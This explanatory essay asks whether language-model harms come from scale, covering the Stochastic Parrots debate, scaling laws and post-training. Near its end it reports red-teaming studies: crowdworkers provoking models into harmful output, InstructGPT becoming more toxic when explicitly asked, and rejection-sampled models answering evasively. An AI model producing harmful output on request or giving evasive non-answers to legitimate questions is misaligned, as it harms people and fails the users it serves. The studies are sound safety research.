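# Are the harms of large language models intrinsic to scale? The critique of building ever larger models, and the replies

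## What is a large language model, and what did its critics say in 2021?

A large language model is a computer system trained to predict pieces of text from the surrounding text. These models answer questions, translate, summarize documents and write software, and they power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. From 2018 onwards, research groups improved them largely by enlarging them, using more adjustable numbers inside the model, more training text and more computing power.

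In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") asked whether language models can be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru had until shortly before co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. The four argued that building larger models brings costs and harms that further growth will not fix, and that research should go in other directions. Supporters of scaling replied that larger and better trained models keep reducing the problems. The two sides still disagree about whether the harms come from size itself or from choices that developers could make differently at any size.

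### How a model learns from text

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The models in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program calculates how small changes to each number inside the model would affect the loss, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

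Those numbers are the model's parameters. Any regularity in the text that helps prediction tends to shape them, whether it is a rule about plurals, the capital of France or a common slur. Nobody writes in the grammar or facts by hand. Some models, including Google's BERT, learn to fill gaps in the middle of a passage instead of continuing it, but the principle is the same.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Most of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of compressed text from the archive to 570 gigabytes by filtering for pages that resembled better sources and removing near-duplicates. It then added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from this mixture. It sampled the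 sources it rated higher more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered web text.

A model at this stage is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given an exam question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions. In 2020, people usually steered such a model by putting examples in its input. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task, without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the examples raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%.

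Post-training goes further because it alters the parameters. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's judgements of which answer is better, or problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI didn't make a version of GPT-3 trained this way the default for its customers until January 2022. The evidence available to critics in 2021 therefore came almost entirely from base models, or from versions of them that researchers had adapted to a single narrow task.

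### Measuring size

Scale has three components: parameters, training data and training compute, the last being the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A simple rule ties them together. To run one token through a model, the computer multiplies once and adds once for each parameter, which makes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about twice as many, another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

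C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23, since the exact parameter count is slightly under 175 billion. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need ten years. By the same accounting, the larger version of BERT took 5.33 × 10^20 operations, roughly 590 times fewer.

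The rule is an approximation that leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another across a passage, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total for models of that period. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, the rule also implies that a developer with a fixed budget of operations can use more parameters only by using fewer tokens, and vice versa.

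Bender and colleagues measured the trend by parameters and by gigabytes of text. These are some of the models they listed:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| RoBERTa (Large) | Facebook | 355 million | 161 GB |
| MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
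| Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count grew about 4,600-fold and the training text about 47-fold, within roughly three years. The two did not always grow together; RoBERTa is hardly larger than BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. Switch-C's parameter count also overstates its size in operation, because each token passes through only a small share of the parameters. Only that share should count in the rule above.

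Few people in the field expected language models to stop growing. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion among experts, several of whom thought that models much larger than GPT-3 would keep gaining abilities. Bender and colleagues also expected models to keep growing as long as larger size went with better performance, but they objected to the harms that came with that growth.

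### The argument of 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* builds a sequence of claims from earlier studies, many of them about BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and reports no new experiments. Its argument depends much more on some of these claims than on others.

It begins with the emissions and expense of training. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated in 2019 that training one model, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. A single training of the basic BERT model, without such a search, took about as much energy as one passenger's share of a flight across America. Bender and colleagues were as concerned with who is harmed by the emissions as with the total. They asked whether it is fair that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental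 harm of ever larger English models, when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High training costs also limit who can do the research and which languages benefit. These objections do not depend on the later claims, since even a model free of prejudice and error would use electricity.

The second claim is that the training text has become too large for anyone to know. It is natural to suppose that a big enough helping of the web must contain everybody's views. Bender and colleagues traced how people drop out along the way:

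- Access to the internet is uneven, and so is participation. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.
- Harassment pushes some groups off the large platforms, and a crawler that follows links is less likely to find the little-linked blogs where they write instead.
- Filters remove still more. The makers of one web collection, which Google used for Switch-C, discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concern sex, and the list inevitably catches pages that gay and transgender people write for one another.

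More text gathered in the same way repeats the same omissions, so the paper calls relying on dataset size for diverse viewpoints "doomed to failure". Collecting more text also leaves developers in documentation debt, with a dataset that nobody documented at the start and that is now too large to document.

Bender and colleagues also argued that the focus on large language models misdirected research effort. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences on language technology since 2018 cited the original BERT paper. Researchers were putting a great deal of effort into getting language models to score well on tests of understanding, although experiments had already shown that some high scores relied on accidental clues in the test questions. The criticism rests on the premise that a system trained only on form, the visible strings of a language, has no access to meaning,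 which is what people use those strings to convey. If so, better scores need not bring machines closer to understanding. Much of the criticism would fail if the premise were wrong, though the neglect of languages that lack terabytes of text would remain.

The fourth claim, that people mistake fluent text for text that someone meant, rests on the same premise. Readers make sense of language by guessing what the writer knows and intends, even when the writer is a stranger. They do the same with a language model's output although, on this view, there is no intention behind it, hence the phrase "stochastic parrot". Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that human evaluators had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from articles by people, which supported the part of the claim about readers. Bender and colleagues added that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organization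 taking responsibility for whether it is true.

The last step in the argument is harm to people whom the technology already serves badly. Most of this harm arises because a model absorbs prejudice from its training text (the second claim) and readers take its output as something somebody meant (the fourth). Prejudiced output hurts members of the group it insults, confirms other readers' stereotypes, and may end up in the next model's training data. Deliberate misuse relies mainly on fluency. Extremists, for instance, could easily fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathizers. Bender and colleagues also feared that smoother output over longer passages would hide the signs of translation errors like the one in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them."

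Two of the harms can occur without a reader being deceived. When a language model is part of a system that sorts or classifies text, its biases can affect decisions about people who never see its output. A model can also store passages from its training data, including personal details, that someone can later extract. This is called memorization, and the paper cites a finding that larger models are more susceptible to it than smaller ones.

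"Too big" thus covers several complaints, which concern different measures of size. The environmental complaint is about compute, both in training and in later use. Documentation debt grows with the amount of data, and memorization, as the paper presents it, grows with the number of parameters. The premise about meaning does not depend on size, since it would hold even for a tiny model trained only on text, but size matters there because it makes the output more convincing. Refuting one complaint therefore does not necessarily refute the others.

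Bender and colleagues did not call for a ban. In their conclusion they asked, "Are ever larger LMs [language models] inevitable or necessary?" They allowed that the answer might be yes, and asked how researchers could then reduce the risks. They gave the example of speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people and had improved partly through larger language models, but they doubted that size was the only way to get better captions. Their general advice was to choose and document data carefully and to think about harms before building anything, which applies whether or not larger models are inevitable or necessary.

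### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before it was published. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), the draft had passed Google's internal review and gone to a conference when, in late November 2020, the executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru's manager had instructions to read her the objections but not send them. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Google ended her employment the next day and cited that message among its reasons. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned. Mitchell, who co-led the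 team, then ran a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google fired her on 19 February 2021 for breaking its conduct and security rules, including by removing confidential documents. Her lawyers said the dismissal followed her "raising concerns of race and gender equity".

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, put the company's case to staff in an email that appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline when the rules required two weeks, and that it "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later work showing much greater efficiency, and discussed bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it. Bender answered in MIT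 Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) that she was willing to add references to the draft, which had 128. The magazine had obtained the draft and found that it mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure bias, but argued that they had not been enough. The published version makes the same argument, objecting that even compressed models rely on large quantities of data and processing. Dean's complaint about missing citations looks weak, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. His objection is a serious reply if read as a prediction that gains in efficiency and work on bias would outpace the problems, though the dispute over Gebru's job could not show whether that prediction was right.

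In 2020 a language model was mostly a tool for specialists. By July 2026 OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Current models go through extensive post-training, search the web, run programs and work through long tasks as agents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for successful answers.

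## What would it mean for a harm to be intrinsic to scale?

A large model can do harm for reasons that have nothing to do with its size. To call a harm intrinsic to scale is to claim that more parameters, more training text and more computing power cannot remove it. People have had at least four different reasons for thinking so, and each leads to its own prediction:

| Where the harm comes from | What should happen as models grow | What would refute the claim |
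|---|---|---|
| Size itself | The harm rises, even with the same kind of text and training | Larger models do no worse than smaller ones that had the same text and training |
| Learning by predicting text | The harm stays flat, or falls only to a floor | It dwindles to almost nothing as base models grow |
| The uncurated web text that large models need | The harm follows the quality of the text | Careful selection makes no difference, or somebody assembles enough well-documented text for a large model |
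| The institutions that can afford large models | The harm depends on who runs the model and under what rules | It stays the same whoever runs the model and whatever the rules |

The computation used in training comes closest to a harm intrinsic to scale. Doubling the parameters while keeping the text the same doubles the arithmetic of training, though emissions need not double, because chips become more efficient and some electricity is cleaner. Memorization may also be close to intrinsic, since Bender and colleagues linked it to the number of parameters. But this is an observed tendency, and a different way of training might weaken it.

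The claim about text prediction rests on the premise that a model learns only form, so more text of the same kind would not supply the missing intention to communicate. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, explained false statements in a similar way, arguing that it is simpler to build a model that mirrors the associations in language than one that represents whether a statement is true. The claim is compatible with errors becoming rarer as models grow, since it holds only that some will remain. That makes the claim hard to refute, because a falling error rate could always level off later. If an error persists in base models of every size but disappears after post-training, text prediction caused it, but users of the finished product won't encounter it.

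The claim about web text has two parts. The first is that the harm comes from what the text contains, which researchers can test by training models of the same size on better and worse text. The second is that large models need uncurated text, and only this part connects the harm to scale. Bender and colleagues' recommendation allows for an exception. They asked developers to budget for documentation and collect only as much text as the budget covers, so a developer with more money for documentation could collect more text.

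Bender and colleagues also worried about training text going out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote and updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained before such a change keeps the older way of talking. Bender and colleagues called this "value-lock" and thought that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain large models often enough to keep up. They allowed that further training of an existing model, which is cheaper than full retraining, might help if someone chose the new text carefully.

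Eryk Salvaggio's *🎯🦜* (2026), a close reading of the paper's passage on parrots, distinguishes text prediction from web text, which are easy to confuse because both concern what a model learns from. He treats prejudice as a product of the collection of text, and regards the claim that a model has no intention to communicate as a different kind of claim. If he is right, better text could reduce a model's prejudice without giving it an intention to communicate.

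Institutions matter because few of them can pay for a large model. Weidinger and colleagues noted that the same organizations often train the models and build the products, and that few outsiders get access to a raw model, so few researchers can look for problems early. On this view, a model could do a lot of harm in one company's hands and little in another's. But the view can easily be stretched to cover any harm, since someone chose to release each harmful product. Testing it would require comparing similar models under different owners or different laws. It also concerns scale only while large models are expensive, because if universities and public bodies could afford comparable ones, size would no longer determine who builds them.

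One harm can have several of these sources. Weidinger and colleagues traced leaks of personal details both to the presence of those details in the training text and to training methods that don't guard against revealing them. Bender and colleagues named the number of parameters as another source. Weidinger and colleagues also pointed out that a later fix, such as filtering the model's output, can be more practical than changing the source.

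### Is size the wrong target?

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (January 2021), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg agreed with most of what Bender and colleagues wrote and urged people to read their paper. But he argued that they had criticized the wrong thing, because none of their concerns was about model size and all of them applied just as well to small models.

Goldberg argued that environmental impact depends on efficiency, and that parameter counts are a poor guide to efficiency. Switch-C, the largest model on the paper's list, was also among the more efficient. Other models reuse the same parameters in several layers, which lowers the count but still requires heavy computation. Switching to small models could even increase the overall impact if they relied on computationally intensive methods. Developers can train small models on unknown or plainly bad text too. Small models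 also parrot, can be just as racist or sexist, and are just as hard to interpret. People were already calling for regulation of the size of language models, and Goldberg feared they would conclude that small ones were safe and take less care with them.

Gebru answered on social media that the paper counts the size of the training data as part of a model's size. She was right about the wording, since the opening sentence measures size by "the number of parameters and size of training data". Goldberg had not read it that way, and he thought the answer didn't fix the argument. Bender and colleagues had shown that a large dataset does not guarantee diversity or quality. He wrote that this means size is not enough, which is different from size being bad. He saw no reason to expect a large amount of high-quality text to be worse than a small amount. Quality might decline beyond some amount of data,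 but someone would have to show that with experiments.

Goldberg's distinction is sound, and it shows that the point about diversity is not an argument against size. It is a much weaker reply to the point about documentation debt, because larger collections take more work to document. Goldberg granted that good text might be hard to gather in large amounts, but he called this a challenge, while Bender and colleagues thought it was a reason to gather less. He also went too far in claiming that none of their concerns involved size. Their concern about memorization did, and value-lock gets worse as retraining gets more expensive.

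Even faults that small and large models share can do more damage in large ones. A small model can be as biased as a large one, but fewer people will rely on it if it writes badly. Bender and colleagues noted that early language models mostly helped other software choose among possible transcriptions or translations, whereas the new ones could summarize documents and answer questions after seeing very few examples. They treated this wider "sphere of influence" as part of scaling up.

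In another reply, posted beneath Goldberg's essay, a reader called DeNeutoy argued that size affects interpretability, the ability to explain how a model arrives at its output. Linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are among the easiest to interpret, but the usual methods would not work on one with a billion weights. Conversely, if a model with 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, people could probably work out how, if necessary by brute-force search. DeNeutoy added that large models need several graphics processors to run, which discourages research into how they work and what biases they have. The two imaginary models show that size can matter in principle, but they are little help in comparing BERT with GPT-3, since nobody could inspect even BERT's 340 million parameters by hand. The expense of the equipment is a more useful point because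 it affects who can check a real model.

### The charge of one-sided politics

Measuring a harm requires deciding what counts as one. Goldberg also objected that Bender and colleagues had made this decision without acknowledging that others might disagree. He read them as wanting models to reflect the world as it should be, according to beliefs he described as North American and left-leaning. He thought it at least as reasonable to want a model that reflects how people actually use language. He argued that a model trained without slurs could not recognize abuse, that historians may want a model of old texts with their prejudices intact, and that offensive words have legitimate uses in novels and rap lyrics. Where such output would hurt people, he doubted that it should be prevented in the language model rather than in the application built around it.

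Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, had already made a related and much harsher criticism in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), working from a draft that circulated in December 2020. He accepted that passing off GPT-3's paragraphs as coherent thought was dangerous, but he called *Stochastic Parrots* advocacy disguised as research. He listed twelve assumptions that he believed readers had to share to find it convincing. These included the claims that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst off, that nothing can offset environmental harm, and that some experts are fit to choose the training text. He complained that the paper listed harms as if benefits did not matter, and he warned that curation could become censorship.

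Some comments from Goldberg's readers also answer Lissack. One reader, deving09, objected that Bender and colleagues had never proposed the fixes Goldberg attacked. This is correct on slurs, since they had criticized filtering by "bad" words partly because it removes text in which people reclaim slurs used against them. Another, jvasilakes, thought it unfair to demand that only the minority declare its assumptions, when researchers who took for granted that bigger is better never had to. A third, MadamePratolungo, argued that text from the web is not a neutral record of the world. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. An anthropologist studying Reddit might want a model to preserve that prejudice, but someone looking for reliable information about Muslims would not.

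Goldberg answered that he had meant only that a model should reflect its data, not that the data reflected the world. He then conceded that current models probably fail to do even this, because they exaggerate what is common in their training text and underrepresent what is rare. This narrows the dispute considerably, since a model that strengthens the prejudices in its text is faulty by his standard as well as by Bender's. After talking to Gebru and others, he had also added a note that readers could agree with nearly everything he had said if they took the paper's list of harms as advice to careful users rather than as rules for every model.

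Some of Lissack's complaints are weaker against the published version than against the draft. In the published version, Bender and colleagues discuss captions for deaf people and ask researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, though they don't estimate the benefits. Weidinger and colleagues covered only risks, but they said so at the outset and wrote that a full ethical evaluation must weigh both benefits and risks. Lissack's doubts about curation are harder to dismiss. A later commenter on Goldberg's page warned that choosing texts by hand can replace the web's biases with the researcher's own, and that small collections miss small groups. The German Credit Dataset, which fairness researchers often use, has only 1,000 entries, so it can hardly reveal anything about the Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000 people in Germany.

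### From models to their builders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had earlier asked whether language models can be too big, criticized the letter's focus on imagined "powerful digital minds" but supported some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out, but they did not ask for a limit on size. They saw the race towards ever larger systems as a set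 of decisions that companies made for profit and that regulation could change.

Bender kept this emphasis in 2026. In her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she identified dehumanization in the research, development and sale of "AI", and urged her audience to speak up about environmental impacts and exploitative labor practices. In her article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she describes the term as marketing that lumps unrelated technologies together, and traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. She is thus criticizing what people do with the technology and in its name. Gebru similarly said, according to Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that AI data centers, which damage the environment, are not really necessary.

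This favors the claim about institutions over the other three. It also supports part of Goldberg's point, since a company can exploit workers or release a careless product with a model of any size. If harms follow from decisions, other decisions could prevent them, so the harms would be intrinsic to scale only if the expense of large models left those decisions to people who would keep making them badly. The four authors kept their premise about text prediction, however. In 2023 they warned that talk of machine minds deceives people into believing a sentient being is behind synthetic text.

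### Comparing like with like

Comparisons between smaller and larger models are easy to misread because developers seldom change only the size. GPT-3 has far more parameters than BERT, but OpenAI also trained it on far more text. Today's chatbots differ from GPT-3 in their post-training as well. If a new chatbot insults people less often than GPT-3 did, the comparison alone cannot show whether the improvement came from its parameters, its training text, its post-training or a filter on its output.

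A better test changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed. Researchers can find the effect of parameters by training base models of several sizes on the same text by the same method. They can find the effect of web text by varying the text while keeping the size constant, and the effect of post-training by comparing one model before and after it. The models that Bender and colleagues listed allow some rough comparisons of this sort. BERT and RoBERTa differ much more in text than in parameters, while Microsoft's T-NLG has twice as many parameters as NVIDIA's MegatronLM and the same text. But each comes from a different company with its own way of training.

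A study that varies the number of parameters while keeping compute constant cannot also keep the amount of data constant. The scaling laws behind much of the optimism about larger models describe how well those models predict text, so researchers have to measure separately how each harm changes with scale.

Suppose a perfect experiment showed that adding parameters to a model made no difference to its prejudice when the training text stayed the same. This would refute the claim that size itself causes prejudice, but it wouldn't settle whether building larger models leads to more prejudice in practice. Bender and colleagues could still reply that developers of much larger models need more text and then choose it less carefully.

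### Harm per use and harm in total

A harm rate is the amount of harm per output or per use. The harm total adds it up over all uses:

harm total = harm rate × number of uses

Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in 1,000, and people use it a million times a day, producing 1,000 harmful answers a day. Its successor gives only one in 10,000, but it is so much more useful that people use it 100 million times a day, producing 10,000 harmful answers a day. Although the rate fell tenfold, use grew a hundredfold, so the total rose tenfold. The total falls only when the rate drops by a larger factor than use grows.

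The developer of such a model could truthfully report that it had become ten times safer, and a critic could also be right that it gave ten times as many harmful answers. Someone choosing between the two models for a particular task needs the rate, while a government dealing with the consequences needs the total. But a rising total does not show that people would be better off without the model, since its benefits also grow with use, and people who gave it up might turn to something worse. This strongly supports Lissack's demand for an account of benefits.

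Weidinger and colleagues observed that the environmental impact of running a model depends on how widely it is deployed, and so on product design and consumer demand as well as on the model. Bender and colleagues had already noted that running a model in a commercial product might eventually use far more energy than training it. They concluded that it may then be better to choose a model that takes little energy to run, even if it took a lot to train. This conclusion fits badly with a simple rule against large training runs.

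For other harms, multiplying the rate by the number of outputs is too simple. A model that reveals someone's private address may do most of the damage the first time, and a thousand repetitions need not make it a thousand times worse. But if a model produces enough prejudiced text that it spreads across the web and into the next model's training data, the next model can produce such text at a higher rate.

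## Why do supporters of scaling expect the problems to shrink?

Supporters of scaling argue that a larger model trained on more text predicts better, and that many faults of language models come from weak prediction. They also argue that a larger model is easier to correct after its initial training. The evidence for easier correction is stronger than the evidence that better prediction reduces harm by itself.

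Confidence in computing power is older than GPT-3. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Most researchers had worked as if the available computing power would stay constant, so adding their own knowledge to a program seemed the best way to improve it. But computation kept getting cheaper, and methods that could use more of it outperformed those built on human knowledge. Sutton advised building in only the means for a program to make its own discoveries. Someone who accepts this will doubt that choosing training text carefully, as Bender and colleagues recommended, can stay as effective as using more text.

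However, Sutton is critical of language models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, understood him to object that the models cannot learn on the job, so developers will need a new design no matter how much they scale the current one.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, applied the argument to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had much the same simple design, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen called such gains the "blessings of scale" and argued that problems that seem to need clever designs go away when the network, the data and the computation all become very large. The scaling hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied at a large enough scale.

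Branwen argues that neural networks learn shallow solutions first, such as memorizing the answers to particular sums. GPT-3's training text contains far too many sums to memorize, so a general procedure for adding eventually takes less room than a list of answers and also predicts better. If this is right, errors that come from shortcuts should fade as models and datasets grow. The implications for prejudice are much less clear, because a model can learn prejudice from its text without taking any shortcut.

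Sam Bowman, then a language technology researcher at New York University, gave a different reason for taking progress seriously in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers who disliked hype had begun to understate what the best systems could do. His main example was a 2017 experiment that made question-answering programs give wrong answers by adding distracting sentences to a passage. Later papers cited it as evidence about current technology, although much better programs had replaced the ones it tested. Bowman thought such claims would damage the credibility researchers needed to deal with present harms, and would leave people unprepared for more capable systems. His warning applies to anyone who judges today's models by BERT or GPT-3, but he did not say that the harms would shrink.

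### The scaling law

Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped to put numbers on the optimism. He and his colleagues found in 2020 that a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, training text and training compute grow, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

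L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains, E is the irreducible loss, which no model could avoid because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the error that comes from having a finite model, and the third is the error that comes from having a finite dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives:

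- Error from finite size: 406.4 / (1.75 × 10^11)^0.34 ≈ 0.06
- Error from finite text: 410.7 / (3 × 10^11)^0.28 ≈ 0.25
- Total: 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 ≈ 2.00

A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a perplexity of e^2.00, or about 7.4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. (The constants belong to the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, so this is an estimate for a model of GPT-3's dimensions and not a measurement of GPT-3.)

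By this formula, GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. Doubling its parameters would reduce the loss by about 0.013, while doubling its text would reduce it by about 0.044, and either change would double the training compute. A model with only 40 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, would need the same compute as GPT-3 and reach a loss of about 1.96. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the general point by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed one with 280 billion with the same training compute. Supporters of scaling therefore had their own reason to stop enlarging models for a while. But they needed several times more text instead, which makes the complaint about undocumented data more pressing.

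Scaling also has diminishing returns. Halving the error from finite size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the error from finite text takes about twelve times as much text. Nobody can observe E directly, so it is uncertain how much improvement remains. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and put E at about 1.82. Under their fit, the total for GPT-3 hardly changes, but the part that scaling could remove shrinks from 0.31 to 0.19.

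### From better prediction to less harm

The formula has no term for harm. Suppose a model has to predict the next word in a sentence about a nurse, where the training text has "she" nine times out of ten and "he" once. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, so training moves the model towards those probabilities, whatever the proportion of men among real nurses.

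Training also discourages exaggeration. A model that gave "she" a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 0.47, which is higher than if it matched the text. Better prediction can therefore stop a model from being more prejudiced than its training data, the fault that Goldberg conceded in his exchange with readers. But it cannot make the model less prejudiced than the data, because matching the data already gives the lowest possible loss.

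Supporters reasonably reply that a better predictor makes better use of context. If an earlier sentence says that the nurse is called David, a strong model will predict "he", where a weak one might follow the stereotype and predict "she". Some prejudiced output is a crude guess of this kind and should become rarer. But when the context gives no such clue, the model still has only the frequencies in its training text to go on. And when the context is itself prejudiced, as on a forum where people trade insults, a better predictor will continue the prejudice more convincingly. Similarly, a model that predicts people's writing well will also predict the popular falsehoods in it.

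The average loss also obscures changes in rare cases. If one token in 10,000 belongs to an abusive passage, even a change of 1.0 in the loss on those tokens changes the average by only 0.0001. A developer could therefore see the average fall without learning whether the abuse was getting better or worse.

### Are larger models easier to correct?

The web text used to train a base model includes insults and apologies, conspiracy theories and careful refutations. Post-training can teach the model which of these to produce. Supporters expect this to work better on larger models, which should already be better at telling them apart and so have less to learn. Post-training may also reduce performance more in smaller models. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found this pattern.

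Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much correction could achieve in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that the reward model scored its answers higher, and called the result InstructGPT.

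The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The additional training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Both Goldberg and Kaplan could cite this result. If a model with 1.3 billion parameters and some human feedback beat one with 175 billion parameters and no such feedback, then GPT-3's size did not make it unhelpful, and making it larger was not the obvious cure. The answers people prefer can also still be harmful. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for respectful answers, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when they explicitly asked for toxic ones, because it had become better at following instructions.

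Researchers at Anthropic tested more directly whether size helps with correction. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers to provoke models into saying offensive or harmful things, a practice called red teaming. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- a plain model, with one sample conversation in its input to make it act as an assistant
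- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 answers and offered only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the same kind of scoring model

The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. At each turn, a worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. The team collected 38,961 attacks. Only the models trained on human feedback became significantly harder to attack successfully as they grew, while the trend for the other three versions was flat. Rejection sampling gave the best protection at every size, though often because the model gave evasive answers.

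The flat trend for plain models is evidence against both the idea that size itself makes models more harmful and the hope that growth alone will make them safer. It is roughly what one would expect if the harm came from text prediction. The improvement in the models trained on feedback supports the claim about correction, but Ganguli and colleagues matched the size of the scoring model to the size of the model in training, so the 52-billion-parameter model also had the largest scoring model. Some of the benefit may have come from better scoring of the answers. The study also tested only three sizes, and about 50 of the workers made some 80% of the attacks.

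Al-Kaswan and colleagues made a wider but looser comparison, sending 509 harmful requests about programming to 70 models. The requests covered malware, copyright breaches, and unfair or dangerous uses such as biased code. Three of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. Among the models whose size was public, larger ones complied less often (a correlation of −0.27) and refused more often (0.21). Both correlations are weak. In a simple linear model, the first means that size accounts for about 7% of the variation in harmful answers.

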